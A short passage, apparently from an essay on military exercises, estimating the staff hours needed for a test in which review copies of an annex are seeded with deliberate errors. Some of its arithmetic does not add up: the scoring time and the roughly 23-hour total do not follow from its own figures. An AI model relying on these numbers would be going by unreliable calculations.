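The last objection is that exercise time is scarce, but a test with four staffs might take fewer than six hours of work per staff. Suppose each staff receives one of the four copies of an annex, and four officers in each staff review it for an hour. Writing and checking 12 errors at 20 minutes each takes four hours, which the control team can do beforehand. The reviews take 16 hours in total. Scoring 48 results at two minutes each, with two scorers, takes a little over three hours, bringing the total to about 23. These times are guesses, but the staffs should be spending some of the 16 hours anyway,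 since they have promised to check every draft. The exercise doesn't have to wait for the reviews, because the clean copy is ready before they begin.
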